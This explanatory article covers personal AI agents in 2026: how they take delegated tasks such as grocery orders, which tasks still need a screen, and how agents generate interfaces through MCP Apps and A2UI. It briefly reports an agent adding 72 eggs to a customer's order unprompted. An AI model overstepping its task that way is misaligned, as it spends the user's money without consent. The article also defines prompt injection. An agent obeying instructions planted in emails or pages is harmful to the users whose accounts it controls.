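# Personal AI agents that build their own interfaces or work without one: how to design delegation to software

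## What is a personal agent, and what does a user hand over to it?

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, using that person's accounts, data and preferences. It can answer email, move appointments, fill in forms, book tables and pay for things. Delegation means giving the system authority to do this, including to make the choices an instruction leaves open. Small companies began selling such agents in 2024, but the idea reached a mass audience only in the second half of 2026.

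Personal agents run on large language models, as chatbots such as ChatGPT do, but differ in what surrounds the model. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*, published in September 2026, lists three differences. Besides responding to questions as a chatbot does, an agent can start work on a schedule or on a trigger, which is an event the user has named in advance, such as the arrival of a certain kind of email. It logs in and does a task that a chatbot could only explain. It also keeps a long-running record of what its user has said, chosen and corrected (the preference profile), while a chatbot keeps a more limited record of past conversations.

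The distinction has become less clear than that list suggests. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that the company added these abilities to its chatbot Claude one at a time: scheduled tasks in February, memory for non-paying users in March, and sending email and changing calendar entries in Microsoft's office software in July. Apple rebuilt its assistant Siri in June, but an October report in Hindustan Times found that it still lacked most of the autonomy of the new agents. It makes more sense to reserve the term for products that combine all three abilities and keep working after the user closes the app.

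### From instruction to result

The weekly grocery order is a good test case because it is dull, frequent and full of small decisions. Suppose Maya, who shops for a family of four, writes to her agent: "Every Thursday evening, order our usual groceries for Saturday morning. Keep it under $180, and nothing with peanuts." This is a recurring task, which the agent repeats without a new request. Maya is invented, but Meta and Google have both linked their agents to the grocery-delivery service Instacart, and Meta advertises an agent that turns a saved recipe video into a shopping list.

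Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* describes the general sequence: the agent works out the user's objective, plans the steps, and uses connected services to complete them. In Maya's case, a timer starts the run on Thursday. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, gathers the text the model will work from: Maya's instruction, the relevant entries in her preference profile, and a list of tools. A tool is any function the harness can run for the model, such as searching a shop's catalogue or reading a calendar. The model then uses this text to write a plan. The plan might be to look up the last few orders, check whether the family is away, fill the basket, compare the total with the limit, pick a delivery slot, and pay.

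The model by itself only produces text. To get something done, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, such as a catalogue search for two litres of whole milk. The harness runs the search and returns the results as text, in this case three brands with their prices, one of them out of stock. The model reads the results and writes the next call. This loop may repeat dozens of times, and the plan can change along the way, as it must when the usual milk has sold out.

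Tools need a way to reach outside services. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for these links, so a developer can build a connection once and use it with different models. Google chose MCP to connect its agent to Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). If a shop has no such connection, the agent can open a web browser and click through pages as a customer would. The browser usually runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in the company's data centre, so the work continues while Maya's phone is locked.

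When it is time to pay, the agent may need Maya's permission. Meta, Google and Anthropic all say their agents ask before spending money. A request to allow or refuse one specific action is an approval prompt. Maya could instead set a standing rule, a permission for a whole kind of action, such as letting the agent buy groceries under $180 but requiring it to ask about anything else. The payment produces an order at the shop, perhaps a message to Maya, and an entry in the activity log, the record she can read of what the agent has done and plans to do. The purchase is a reversible action, one she can undo at small cost within a known time, while the shop accepts free cancellations, but not after the groceries have been delivered.

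### Three ways to meet the user

That sequence doesn't determine what Maya sees. The most common interface in 2026 is a screen or chat with a layout that designers chose in advance. Meta's agent runs in something like a text thread, with a browser that the user can watch at work, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Anthropic's has one continuing conversation, a tab for tasks in progress and a section for finished work, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. With either kind of interface, Maya would get a message with the total and a link to the basket.

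A generated interface, also called generative UI, is a screen, form or small application that a model creates or assembles for one request. Google announced in May 2026 that its Gemini app now designs responses in real time, with interactive timelines and graphics instead of long blocks of text. Claude has drawn custom charts and diagrams inside its answers since March. Maya's agent might build a page showing only the four sold-out items, each beside two substitutes and the difference in price. She would tap a substitute for each item and then have no further need for the page.

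In a silent action, the agent neither shows nor asks the user anything beforehand. If it is ordering groceries, she sees nothing until they arrive. Gizmodo (2026) reported a Google demonstration in which the agent silently kept a list of what neighbours were bringing to a block party and updated it whenever a related email came in.

One product can use all of these, sometimes within a single task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), for example, suggests that a traveller have booking details added to a spreadsheet automatically, but that a business owner have replies to customers saved as drafts for review. It also matters whether the agent is silently reading something, such as Maya's calendar, or silently changing something, such as by placing an order with her money. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that OpenAI lets its agents do unprompted background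 research only with read-only tools, which cannot send messages or alter anything in an app.

### The agents of late 2026

The current wave of personal agents began in November 2025, when the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw, an open-source program. It has free access to the user's own computer and apps and does not confine the user to a dedicated browser or app. The Week's *Muse* calls it a leap beyond earlier systems that could see a screen and move a cursor, and names it as the inspiration for Meta's product.

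Google announced Gemini Spark in May 2026. It works mainly inside Google's own services. For example, it can check monthly credit card statements for new subscription fees, or pull deadlines from school emails and send both parents a daily digest. Users can also email it at its own Gmail address, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague*. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company xAI, entered public beta in August. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, classes Grok Bot, OpenClaw and Meta's agent as persistent agents, which retain context and keep working over time.

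Meta released Muse on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can send email, book travel, negotiate a lower bill and return to the user when something changes or needs approval, and its safeguards include a second agent that checks Muse's traffic. Muse can also phone American businesses to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. Its closest rival, Instinct, comes from a one-year-old startup of the same name. Users text Instinct, and it checks them in for flights, looks for tickets to sold-out concerts and arranges dinners with friends.

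OpenAI and Anthropic have designed their agents for work instead. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Users name each Dot and connect it to apps chosen from more than 4,000. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test by the journalist Casey Newton, whose Dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped complete an insurance form by finding the lease and checking budget documents. Claude Duet, which Anthropic released as a research preview on 21 October, sends a morning brief based on the user's email and calendar, drafts replies and builds things such as financial forecasts. Anthropic concedes that Duet is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

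Maya's order is therefore closer to what Muse and Instinct are for, though the division is not strict. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot saw from the calendar that its user would be working through dinner and suggested food deliveries, with prices.

The comparison below covers the five newest company agents whose terms of access are clear. Details for the last two come from Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026), ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) and Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*.

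| Agent | Where the user reaches it | Who can use it | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Own app, WhatsApp, web | Anyone in the US and Canada, and since late November the UK; free, with US plans at $20 and $100 a month | Meta, Axios, The Week |
| Instinct | iMessage, WhatsApp | People whom a friend invites or the company picks from a waitlist | Hindustan Times |
| Gemini Spark | Gemini app, email | Paying subscribers to Google's AI plans, in certain countries | Google, The Next Web |
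| Dots | ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams | ChatGPT subscribers on Pro (from $100 a month), Business Premium and Enterprise plans | Digital Trends, Engadget |
| Claude Duet | Own app, web | US subscribers on Pro and Max plans, from a waitlist | ETV Bharat |

Adoption figures exist mainly for Muse and Instinct. The data provider Sensor Tower counted more than 2.5 million downloads of the Muse app in its first weeks and more than 10 million a little over a month after its debut. ChatGPT's mobile app had 3.7 million over the same period after its own launch. The comparison somewhat overstates Muse's lead, since ChatGPT had already been on the web for months when its app appeared. By late November, The Week put Muse at 11 million downloads in the US and Canada. If that figure is comparable to Sensor Tower's 10 million, most of the downloads came in the first five or six weeks. Downloads are a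 poor measure of use, but the October report in Hindustan Times said Muse was keeping its users at about the same rate as ChatGPT.

In October Instinct claimed that its number of users was growing by about 10% a day, which would double it every week or so and which no product can sustain for long. The company also says that around half of those who sign up still use it at least weekly after the first month, and that about 40% connect a credit card within three weeks. These rates are high for software to which users hand over so much, but people who wait for an invitation are keener than the general public, and the rates may not hold for the millions who tried Muse because it was free.

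### What the user hands over

The credit card figure concerns access, the most visible thing a user hands over. SiliconANGLE notes that Muse needs connections to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps to do everything Meta advertises. Maya's order needs only a shop account, a way to pay and perhaps a calendar. But an agent that can also search her messages may learn that Saturday's guest is vegetarian, so each extra connection brings some benefit as well as exposing more of her data. Connecting her mailbox also exposes what other people wrote to her. Access also creates a risk of prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in an email, web page or file for an instruction from the user. To narrow access, Meta separates permission to read from permission to write, and lets users limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. The user's consent may not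 be enough, since Amazon has blocked Muse and HotNews reports that several American banks restrict agents. Designers need to work out how little access a task requires and how to contain the damage when the agent misuses it.

Discretion is harder to see, because the user hands it over by leaving things out of the instruction. Maya specified a day, a spending limit and one allergy. She did not define "usual", choose between a more expensive brand and a smaller pack, or say whether a half-price offer justifies buying double. One of Google's sample instructions for Spark hands over discretion explicitly, by asking the agent to find local events every Friday and, if one to three of them are highly recommended, add them straight to the calendar. The agent decides which events qualify and then acts on that decision. The Week reports a cruder case, in which an agent that nobody has confirmed to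 be Muse added 72 eggs to a customer's shopping unprompted. This is overreach, an action outside the task the user assigned, and a spending limit alone might not have prevented it, since eggs are cheap. The designer therefore has to decide how the agent learns what its user would have chosen, and when it should ask instead of guessing.

People most want to hand over the work of keeping watch. Maya stops watching the fridge and the shop's prices, and after a few good weeks she stops watching the agent too. What she hears about then depends on the agent's judgement of what is worth a message. Claude Duet checks connected accounts every few hours and messages the user only about what seems to need attention. Anthropic admits that Duet can misjudge urgency, and plans to let users set how often it writes and on which subjects. More messages would not necessarily help. Anthropic writes in *Claude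 Tag now reads even more of the room*, about a related product for teams, that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one", and it grades that agent partly on when it stays quiet. The hard part of designing the grocery order is choosing the few things Maya should still see. If her child leaves for college in the fifth week and the agent is still buying the child's lunches in the ninth, she needs to see enough to notice.

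## Which tasks still need a screen?

Maya wants food in her kitchen on Saturday, and she searches, scrolls and fills in forms on a grocery site only to get it. If an agent can get her the same food from one written instruction, she no longer needs the site's screens. Some designers and computer scientists apply this reasoning to nearly all software. They think people put up with screens only to get a result, so an agent that delivers the result makes the screen unnecessary.

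The argument assumes that people know what they want before they start and can tell afterwards whether they got it. Both assumptions hold fairly well for buying milk but less well for choosing a flat or a holiday. Much of the disagreement over the past thirty years arose because each side had a different kind of task in mind.

### The case against the screen

The idea that computers should disappear owes much to Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the research centre Xerox PARC. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he wrote that the most profound technologies disappear into everyday life, and gave writing as his example. Writing is still visible on street signs, billboards and sweet wrappers, but literate people read it without thinking about the technology. In slides for a talk the next year, Weiser (1992) described writing as "literally visible, effectively invisible".

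In *The World is Not a Desktop* (1993), Weiser rejected the intelligent agent as a model for future computers because it makes the computer visible. "A good tool is an invisible tool," he wrote, giving the examples of eyeglasses and a blind man's cane, which let people attend to the world instead of the tool. In another text, which Karl's Technology has reposted, he compared calling a strong assistant to lift a heavy object with becoming effortlessly stronger and lifting it oneself. He thought both were good at times, but that most work on better computers had aimed at the assistant. The novelist Robin Sloan revived the argument in *Eyeballs, not assistants* (2025), where he judged one page of Weiser's 1992 slides more accurate than all the pitches for AI agents combined.

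Weiser and his colleague John Seely Brown later proposed "calm technology". *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996) describes it as technology that moves between the edge and the centre of attention. For example, a driver ignores the sound of the engine but notices at once when it is unusual. This standard is hard for a silent action to meet. An agent that orders Maya's groceries unseen gives her no such background signal, so she may not notice a change until the wrong food arrives.

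Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab started from a different problem, that people had too much to do. Her 1994 paper *Agents that reduce work and information overload* criticised direct manipulation, in which people click and drag visible objects. In a passage that Elon University quotes, she objected that this style of interface makes the user start every task and monitor every event, which she thought would be too much for untrained people on future networks. According to course notes from Brandeis University, she proposed "indirect management" instead. The person and the agent would both start conversations, watch for events and do tasks, and the agent would become more useful as it learned the person's habits. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, also in Elon University's collection, she doubted that better interfaces would solve the problem.

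The designer Golden Krishna gave the argument its slogan in a 2012 essay and a 2015 book, *The Best Interface Is No Interface*. One of his examples was a phone app for unlocking a car. The driver has to take out the phone, wake it, find the app and press a button, when a sensor in the door could recognise the key in the driver's pocket. The example is persuasive because someone who pulls the handle of their own car almost certainly wants to get in, but few requests to a personal agent are that easy to interpret.

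In *Hello AI Agents* (February 2025), Jakob Nielsen, who has written about web usability since the 1990s, predicted that people would eventually deal only with their agents, which would visit websites and operate software for them. A website's look and feel would then stop mattering because no human would see it. He expected many professionals to have semi-autonomous helpers by 2027. He thought an assistant that people trust completely might have to wait for superintelligence, which he expected in 2030, and that people would probably start letting agents use credit cards on their own that same year. He still expected companies to need websites for at least ten more years because some customers would keep browsing by hand.

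The forecast for professionals looks sound so far, given what Dots and Claude Duet already do. People may be connecting credit cards sooner than he predicted, since Instinct reports that many of its users have done so, but connecting a card is different from letting the agent spend without asking.

Nielsen's second essay, *No More User Interface?* (May 2025), is more cautious. He accepts that interfaces may shrink to a few notifications or vanish, but he also wants designers to build on-screen dashboards that list an agent's tasks with their status and cost, and let the user pause or reverse them. Together, the essays describe the agent's interface growing as the shop's disappears. Maya would see whatever her agent selected for her instead of the pages the shop designed.

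### Control, prediction and responsibility

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, debated Maes at two conferences in early 1997. A magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). He used the term for interfaces in which people select things by pointing, take small, reversible steps, and see the effect within a tenth of a second. He argued that people who can see the effect of each action learn to predict the next one, which gives them control, and that people in control are willing to take responsibility for what they do.

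He supported this with software from his laboratory. FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users narrowed the selection with sliders, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained. A version for a juvenile justice department plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days staff took to decide on a treatment plan. The chart showed far more cases over the 25-day limit than the staff had expected. It also showed odd lines that the researchers took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found young people from one county who had all come in on the same day on the same drug charge.

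Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern of this kind. That argument is weaker now, because a current language model could probably find the cluster if someone asked it to look for anything strange. But the user would have to think of asking, and nobody at the department was looking for drug raids when the raids appeared in the chart. The user would also depend on the model's judgement of what is strange.

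Shneiderman also pointed out that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms who are unsure what the automation will do tend to switch it off during an emergency, even when it might have helped. He objected to talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" partly because it suggests that the computer is responsible for a failure, when the cause is a programmer or an operator.

Maes answered that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want someone else to do the repair. She decides what to have fixed and lets the mechanic handle the details. This is a good reply to the claim that a better screen would make delegation unnecessary, since it explains why people who can order groceries themselves still want to stop doing it.

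Her position in the debate was much more moderate than her earlier writing. She called agents a complement to well-designed interfaces and insisted that users must be able to bypass the agent. She said no agent could predict every film she might want to watch. She had also kept to tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build an agent that is always right. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt itself out of sight, as a car engine does, provided that what the user sees stays predictable.

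Shneiderman and Maes both got something wrong about the future. Shneiderman thought that conversation with computers had failed commercially and that speech would remain a niche tool, but people now use personal agents by conversing with them. Maes restricted agents to tasks where mistakes would do little harm, but today's agents send email and spend money. Shneiderman's concern about responsibility therefore applies more strongly to Muse or Instinct than to the agents of 1997.

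### Would agents make accessibility unnecessary?

Nielsen's most contentious claim is that agents will make accessible web design unnecessary. He thinks guidelines for coding websites that disabled people can use have failed since they first appeared in 1999. A blind user typically hears a page read aloud in sequence, although its designer laid it out for the eye. An agent could view and operate the page as a sighted person would, then communicate with the user in whatever way suits them. It could also click small buttons for someone with a tremor or simplify text for someone who reads poorly. Nielsen expects disabled people to adopt agents early, probably by 2027, because the web serves them so badly now.

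Agents may well help with all of this, but websites still need to be accessible, mainly so that blind users can check what their agents tell them. If Maya doubts her agent's account of the basket, she can look at the shop's site. A blind user can do the same only if the shop codes the page for a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud. If the shop stops doing that, blind users lose Maes's right to bypass the agent, and they will have more trouble detecting its mistakes than sighted users do, even though they depend on it more.

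Fees, waiting lists and country restrictions also keep many people from using an agent. A disabled customer who can use a shop only through an agent loses access when the shop blocks that agent, as Amazon has blocked Muse. That customer must also give a technology company passwords and personal data that other customers can keep private.

A summary doesn't replace exploration, because some blind people want to browse, as sighted people do. When an audience member asked in 1997 what visual interfaces offered blind people, Shneiderman replied that many blind people are strong at spatial thinking and can move quickly around a layout if they have commands for left, right, up and down. Every agent also has its own interface, with approval prompts, settings and an activity log, and this has to work for disabled users before the agent can help them with anything else.

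Nielsen's own figures are a reason for patience. He cites a study of 3,000 websites from February 2025 in which AI agents accounted for 0.2% of an average site's traffic, though he thinks the true share may have been higher. The share has presumably risen since, but a site that neglected its human visitors because of his forecast would fail disabled people for years before agents could make up for it.

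### What people use a screen for

Whether a task still needs a screen depends on what the person uses the screen for. The most obvious use is comparison. One small page can show four substitutes for sold-out groceries with their prices, while a voice interface has to read them out one at a time as the listener tries to remember the earlier ones. Shneiderman similarly objected that spoken commands take up short-term memory people need for solving the problem, whereas they can point at things and think at the same time.

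People also discover what is possible by browsing. A shopper who would have asked for dried lentils sees that the shop sells them cooked, but an empty message box doesn't show such options. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop with 12 Google employees, one of whom said they sometimes didn't know "what's possible to ask". That participant proposed that the agent make suggestions, so discovery doesn't always require a page to browse.

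People form some preferences only while looking at the options. Someone who wants a two-bedroom flat near the station might see one farther away with a balcony and decide it is worth the longer walk. An agent that strictly applied the original instruction would have hidden that flat and reported a successful search. This is the hardest case for the no-interface argument, because the person did not yet have the goal the agent was supposed to serve.

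Forms are useful for entering exact data. A calendar on a booking page doesn't let anyone pick 30 February, and a separate box for the unit makes it clear whether an amount is in milligrams or millilitres. But once an agent has the data on file, nobody needs to enter it again.

A person can fairly be held responsible for a result only if she had a chance to see that something was wrong. At the second 1997 debate, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, unaware that it focused only on a small area in the centre of the frame. Almost all the pictures were unusable, and Shneiderman found out only when he went through the slides. He divided the blame between himself for poor instructions, the colleague who pressed the button, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

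The table applies these functions to three tasks.

| Use of a screen | Renewing a prescription | Choosing a flat | The weekly grocery order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare options | Rarely | Yes: rent, size, commute | For substitutes |
| Discover what is possible | No | Yes | Now and then |
| Form a preference while looking | No | Yes, and again at the viewing | In the first order or two |
| Enter exact data | Already on file | Once, for the application | Once: address, allergy, limit |
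| Check the result | Drug, strength, quantity | Terms of the lease | Total, substitutes, peanuts |
| Take responsibility | Patient confirms, prescriber approves | Tenant signs | Maya pays |

An agent can renew an unchanged prescription without a screen. A message with the name of the drug, its strength and the collection time gives the patient enough information to catch a mistake. Although the stakes are high, a screen isn't needed if one line of text contains everything the patient would check. If the strength has changed, the patient should see the old and new prescriptions side by side.

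Someone choosing a flat needs a screen when comparing the shortlist. The agent can watch the listings, discard those far over budget and book the viewings without showing anything. The shortlist should be visual and include a few flats that break one of the person's stated rules, so that they can find out whether the rule was wrong. They still have to visit the flats in person.

Maya needs a screen for her grocery order at first, because she can recognise her usual yoghurt among thirty more easily than she can describe it. After that, a message is enough in most weeks. When several items have sold out, a small generated interface for choosing substitutes is worth a minute of her attention.

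A task can go without a screen when the user can state in advance everything that would change their decision. Selling a second-hand CD in Kasbah, a marketplace that Maes's group tested with 200 people, came close to this ideal. A user could tell an agent to sell the CD within two months, ask for $12 and accept no less than $9. The seller didn't need to browse or work out what they liked, and the worst likely outcome was a loss of a few dollars. Most tasks meet the condition only in part, so an agent should be able to open a screen partway through a task.

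### The same question in different settings

Even a question that needs no screen has to reach the user, and the best form depends on where she is. Google's Sensible Agent, described by Lee and colleagues, is a prototype for augmented-reality headsets, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view. It offers help before the wearer asks, and chooses both what to offer and how to present it.

The process begins with a trigger, such as a pause in what the wearer is doing. The system takes one image from the headset's camera, and a language model works out from it where the wearer is, what the wearer is doing and whether their hands are busy. A second model estimates the noise level from the sound. In the prototype, the researchers typed in some facts by hand, such as whether the wearer was in a hurry or knew the place. The language model then receives this description along with six worked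 examples, and writes a suggestion in one of three formats:

- a multiple-choice question, if several kinds of help seem plausible
- a yes-or-no question, if one kind is very likely but needs confirmation
- a small icon at the edge of view, if the system is nearly certain and little is at stake

The model also selects whether to show the suggestion, speak it, or do both. Finally, the system enables only the ways to answer that suit the situation. It turns off voice input in a noisy place and lets a cook with wet hands nod or tilt their head. A shopper rushing through a familiar supermarket hears an offer to read out the grocery list and can answer yes or no. A visitor absorbed in a painting in a crowded museum gets only an icon.

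The worked examples came from a study in which 40 people each considered 24 everyday scenarios, described the help they would want, and picked a format for it. In 937 of the 960 responses, they saw at least some use for help. Overall, they chose multiple choice 42% of the time, yes-or-no questions 36%, and icons 22%. Multiple choice rose to 50% in unfamiliar places, yes-or-no questions to 48% under time pressure, and icons to 40% in socially sensitive situations. The participants were responding to imagined situations, and most had used such headsets before.

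Few participants kept to one format. Lee and colleagues counted a person as consistent for an activity, such as cooking, if the person chose the same format in at least 80% of its scenarios, and found 23 consistent cases out of a possible 240. The figure of 240 looks too high, since each person worked on only three of the six activities. That would make 120 possible cases, of which about a fifth were consistent, instead of about a tenth. Either way, a single setting for how a person likes to be asked would suit few of these people.

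Ten Google employees aged 24 to 36 then tested the prototype. Each worked through twelve scenarios, some in 360-degree video and others on a physical set, using both Sensible Agent and a voice assistant that waited for a spoken request.

| Average result | Sensible Agent | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (0–100) | 21.1 | 65.0 |
| Effort (0–100) | 20.3 | 67.2 |
| Overall workload (0–100) | 20.6 | 43.3 |
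| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 81.3 | 76.7 |
| Preference (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Time per interaction | 28.5 seconds | 16.4 seconds |

Sensible Agent took much longer because it made a suggestion and then waited for an answer, but people found it far less work. The difference in usability was small enough to be due to chance. In a blog post about the project, Du and Lee (2025) take people's strong preference for it as a sign that the delay was acceptable, particularly around other people. That is plausible for a museum but less certain for someone running for a train, since the test participants were only pretending to be late.

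The participants' comments help explain the scores. All ten found multiple choice especially helpful in unfamiliar situations, and one said it let them "just pick" without knowing what to want. The most discreet formats had drawbacks. One participant needed three seconds to work out what an icon meant. Five said that answering by gaze interfered with reading, and they looked away from the panel to avoid selecting something by accident.

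The test did not isolate the benefit of adapting the format. The two systems differed both in who spoke first and in how the wearer could reply, so perhaps any assistant that made sensible suggestions would have beaten one that waited for a question. A comparison with an agent that always displayed the same menu would have been fairer, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include one. An experimenter also started each exchange by hand, so the study did not test whether such a system can pick a good moment to interrupt.

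For an agent on a phone, the useful finding is that the format should depend on both the number of plausible answers and the user's surroundings. If the usual milk has sold out while Maya is cooking, the agent can ask aloud whether another brand will do, and she can answer without washing her hands. If four items have sold out, it should wait until she can look at her phone, as long as the shop's deadline allows. The study's scenarios involved menus, exercise and museum labels, where mistakes would matter little, so it is still unknown whether people would notice a wrong dose or price before nodding to approve it.

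## How does an agent build an interface on the spot, and how good is the result?

Google's Sensible Agent chose among three small formats designed in advance. A phone or laptop screen has room for tables, maps, sliders and forms, and the developer has to decide how much of the interface to leave to the model. The model can fill in a component that people have already built, arrange approved components into a new screen, or write the code for an entire page.

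Maya's four sold-out groceries can show the difference.

### Filling in a ready-made component

The simplest method leaves no design work to the model. Someone at the shop or at the agent's company designs a card with spaces for a product's photo, name and price, and a button to choose it. The harness offers this card to the model as a tool, with a description of what belongs in each space. When the milk sells out, the model writes a tool call that names the card and gives a substitute's details. The app checks the details, draws the card and waits. If Maya taps the button, the app returns a product number, so the model doesn't have to interpret a reply like "the second one, I think".

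Even one component can save a lot of typing. Wang and Tian describe a customer who asks a chatbot for a table for two at 7pm tomorrow in *Developer's guide to Gemini Enterprise and A2UI integration* (2026). The chatbot asks which day, and then what time. They argue that a date picker would have settled it in one tap.

MCP Apps, an extension of the Model Context Protocol, lets outside companies supply the components. A service can attach an interface, written in ordinary web code, to one of its tools, and the assistant shows that interface inside the conversation when the model uses the tool. Maya's shop could then design the basket page that appears in her agent's app. Because the code comes from an outside company, the assistant runs it in a sandboxed iframe, a frame within the page with restricted permissions. The Decoder reports that the assistant can also inspect the code before showing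 the interface, log the messages that pass in and out of the frame, and require the user's consent for some of the interface's actions.

MCP Apps spread quickly. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project proposed it in November 2025 with Anthropic, OpenAI and the earlier open-source project MCP-UI. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) launched it in January 2026, Claude supported it immediately and ChatGPT was due to follow that week. By April, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026), several programming tools had also added it, and OpenAI had made it the standard way for outside developers to build interactive features in ChatGPT. Google now says Gemini can show these apps too.

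A ready-made component works only in situations its designers foresaw. If the shop has no reasonable substitute for the fresh basil, Maya may have to choose between dried basil and a different dinner, and no ready-made card offers that choice.

### Composing a screen from a catalogue

A2UI, short for "agent to user interface", is an open format that Google started so that a model could design a screen from ready-made parts. Google's *Introducing A2UI* explains that agents from different companies increasingly work together, so an app may have to show a screen from an agent its owner doesn't control. Running that agent's code would be risky, so with A2UI the agent sends a description of the screen instead. The app then draws the screen using only parts from a catalogue that its own developers have approved, such as text, cards and buttons.

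The description is in JSON, a plain-text format made of labelled values. This invented and slightly simplified message would offer Maya two kinds of milk:

```json
{
  "version": "v1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "sold_out_milk",
    "catalogId": "grocery_parts",
    "components": [
      {"id": "root", "component": "Column",
       "children": ["heading", "first", "second"]},
      {"id": "heading", "component": "Text",
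       "text": "Your usual milk has sold out"},
      {"id": "first", "component": "ProductButton",
       "label": {"@path": "/a/name"}, "price": {"@path": "/a/price"},
       "action": {"event": {"name": "choose", "context": {"product": "a"}}}},
      {"id": "second", "component": "ProductButton",
       "label": {"@path": "/b/name"}, "price": {"@path": "/b/price"},
       "action": {"event": {"name": "choose", "context": {"product": "b"}}}}
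    ],
    "dataModel": {
      "a": {"name": "Hill Farm whole milk", "price": "$4.10"},
      "b": {"name": "Own-brand whole milk", "price": "$3.20"}
    }
  }
}
```

The list of components gives each part of the screen an ID. The column called "root" holds the other parts and refers to them by their IDs, so the model can write one flat list instead of nesting the parts inside one another. According to A2UI's own description on GitHub, such a list is easier for language models to produce piece by piece. The app can start drawing before the list is complete and put placeholders where parts are missing.

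The data model stores the names and prices separately, and each "@path" entry points to one of them. So if the price of the own-brand milk rises, the agent sends only the new price, and the app updates the button without redrawing the rest. The specification, A2UI (2025), has separate messages for creating a screen, changing its parts, changing its data and deleting it.

When Maya taps the second button, the app sends the agent a message named "choose" with product "b" attached. The agent can also have the app include the entire data model in every reply, so the agent receives anything else she has filled in. The agent can then put the milk in the basket and delete the screen.

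The model first needs a list of the available parts. Google's *A2UI v0.9* (2026) describes a developer's kit that turns this catalogue into instructions for the model, then checks and repairs the model's JSON as it arrives. Writing full JSON is slow, though, and leaves room for formatting errors, so on 27 October Google made a shorter notation, A2UI Express, the default. The model writes the short version and an ordinary program converts it to JSON. Thomas reports in *Google A2UI Express veut accélérer les interfaces générées par IA* that Google claims this reduces both the delay and the amount of text by up to a factor of three, and adds that the gain will depend on the screen and the model.

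Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed on 11 November 2026. *A2UI 1.0* (Motwani, 2026) names Atlassian, Alation, Bloomberg and ByteDance among the companies building with it. One addition lets an open screen request information from the agent, so an appointment picker can check which times are still free. Another lets the server put sensitive values into the screen without the model receiving them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌AI新协议正式发布，字节跳动已提前布局* (2026). The same report shows adoption lagging behind the standard. Google's own Gemini Enterprise still supported version 0.9.1, ByteDance's software was on 0.9, and one of the main Android libraries was in early testing.

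Most of the companies that Google names make business software, but one of their uses would suit a personal agent well. In Atlassian's project tracker, Jira, a team can assign a task to an agent. If the agent lacks a detail or needs a decision, it places a question card inside the task, and the team answers there. Maya's question about milk could likewise appear in the grocery order instead of in a long chat.

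OpenAI uses a similar approach in Intelligent UI, which it launched in ChatGPT on 7 October. The model arranges parts from OpenAI's library, and a compiler displays them while the model is still writing, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Smarter And Interactive With An Intelligent UI* (2026). OpenAI's examples include a road trip on a map and a calculator for splitting a bill.

### Writing the whole page

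A model that writes code can build interfaces that aren't in any catalogue. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), a blog post, introduced a Google Research system that takes any request and returns a complete web page, including images, that runs in the user's browser. When asked to explain fractals in depth, the system produced a page with a calculator for fractal dimension, sliders for growing a Koch snowflake step by step, and two linked pictures in which moving the mouse over one redrew the other.

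The version in the post uses the model Gemini 3 Pro with three additions. A server gives the model tools, mainly web search and image generation. The results can go to the model to improve the page, or straight to the user's browser to save time. A long set of instructions covers the goal, how to plan, how to format the page and call the tools, and which common errors to avoid, with examples. After the model finishes, small programs called post-processors correct the faults that still tend to occur.

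The user's input often has no way to reach the agent. When someone moves a slider, the page's own code recalculates the result without involving the model. That is fine for learning about fractals, but Maya could choose all four substitutes on the page without her agent receiving her choices. Unless the developer adds a channel for them, such as the one MCP Apps provides, she has to type them into the chat.

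Google began testing such pages in its Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chat-style part of Google Search, in November 2025. By 19 August 2026 they were live in AI Mode worldwide in English, according to Search Engine Journal's *Generative UI Could Turn Google Into Your Booking.com*.

| | Ready-made component | Screen from a catalogue | Whole page of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Only situations the designers foresaw | New layouts, approved parts | Nearly anything a browser can run |
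| Consistency | The same every time | Familiar parts in varying layouts | Varies, unless the instructions fix a style |
| Speed | Fastest, since the model supplies only values | Slower, but parts appear one by one | Up to a minute or two |
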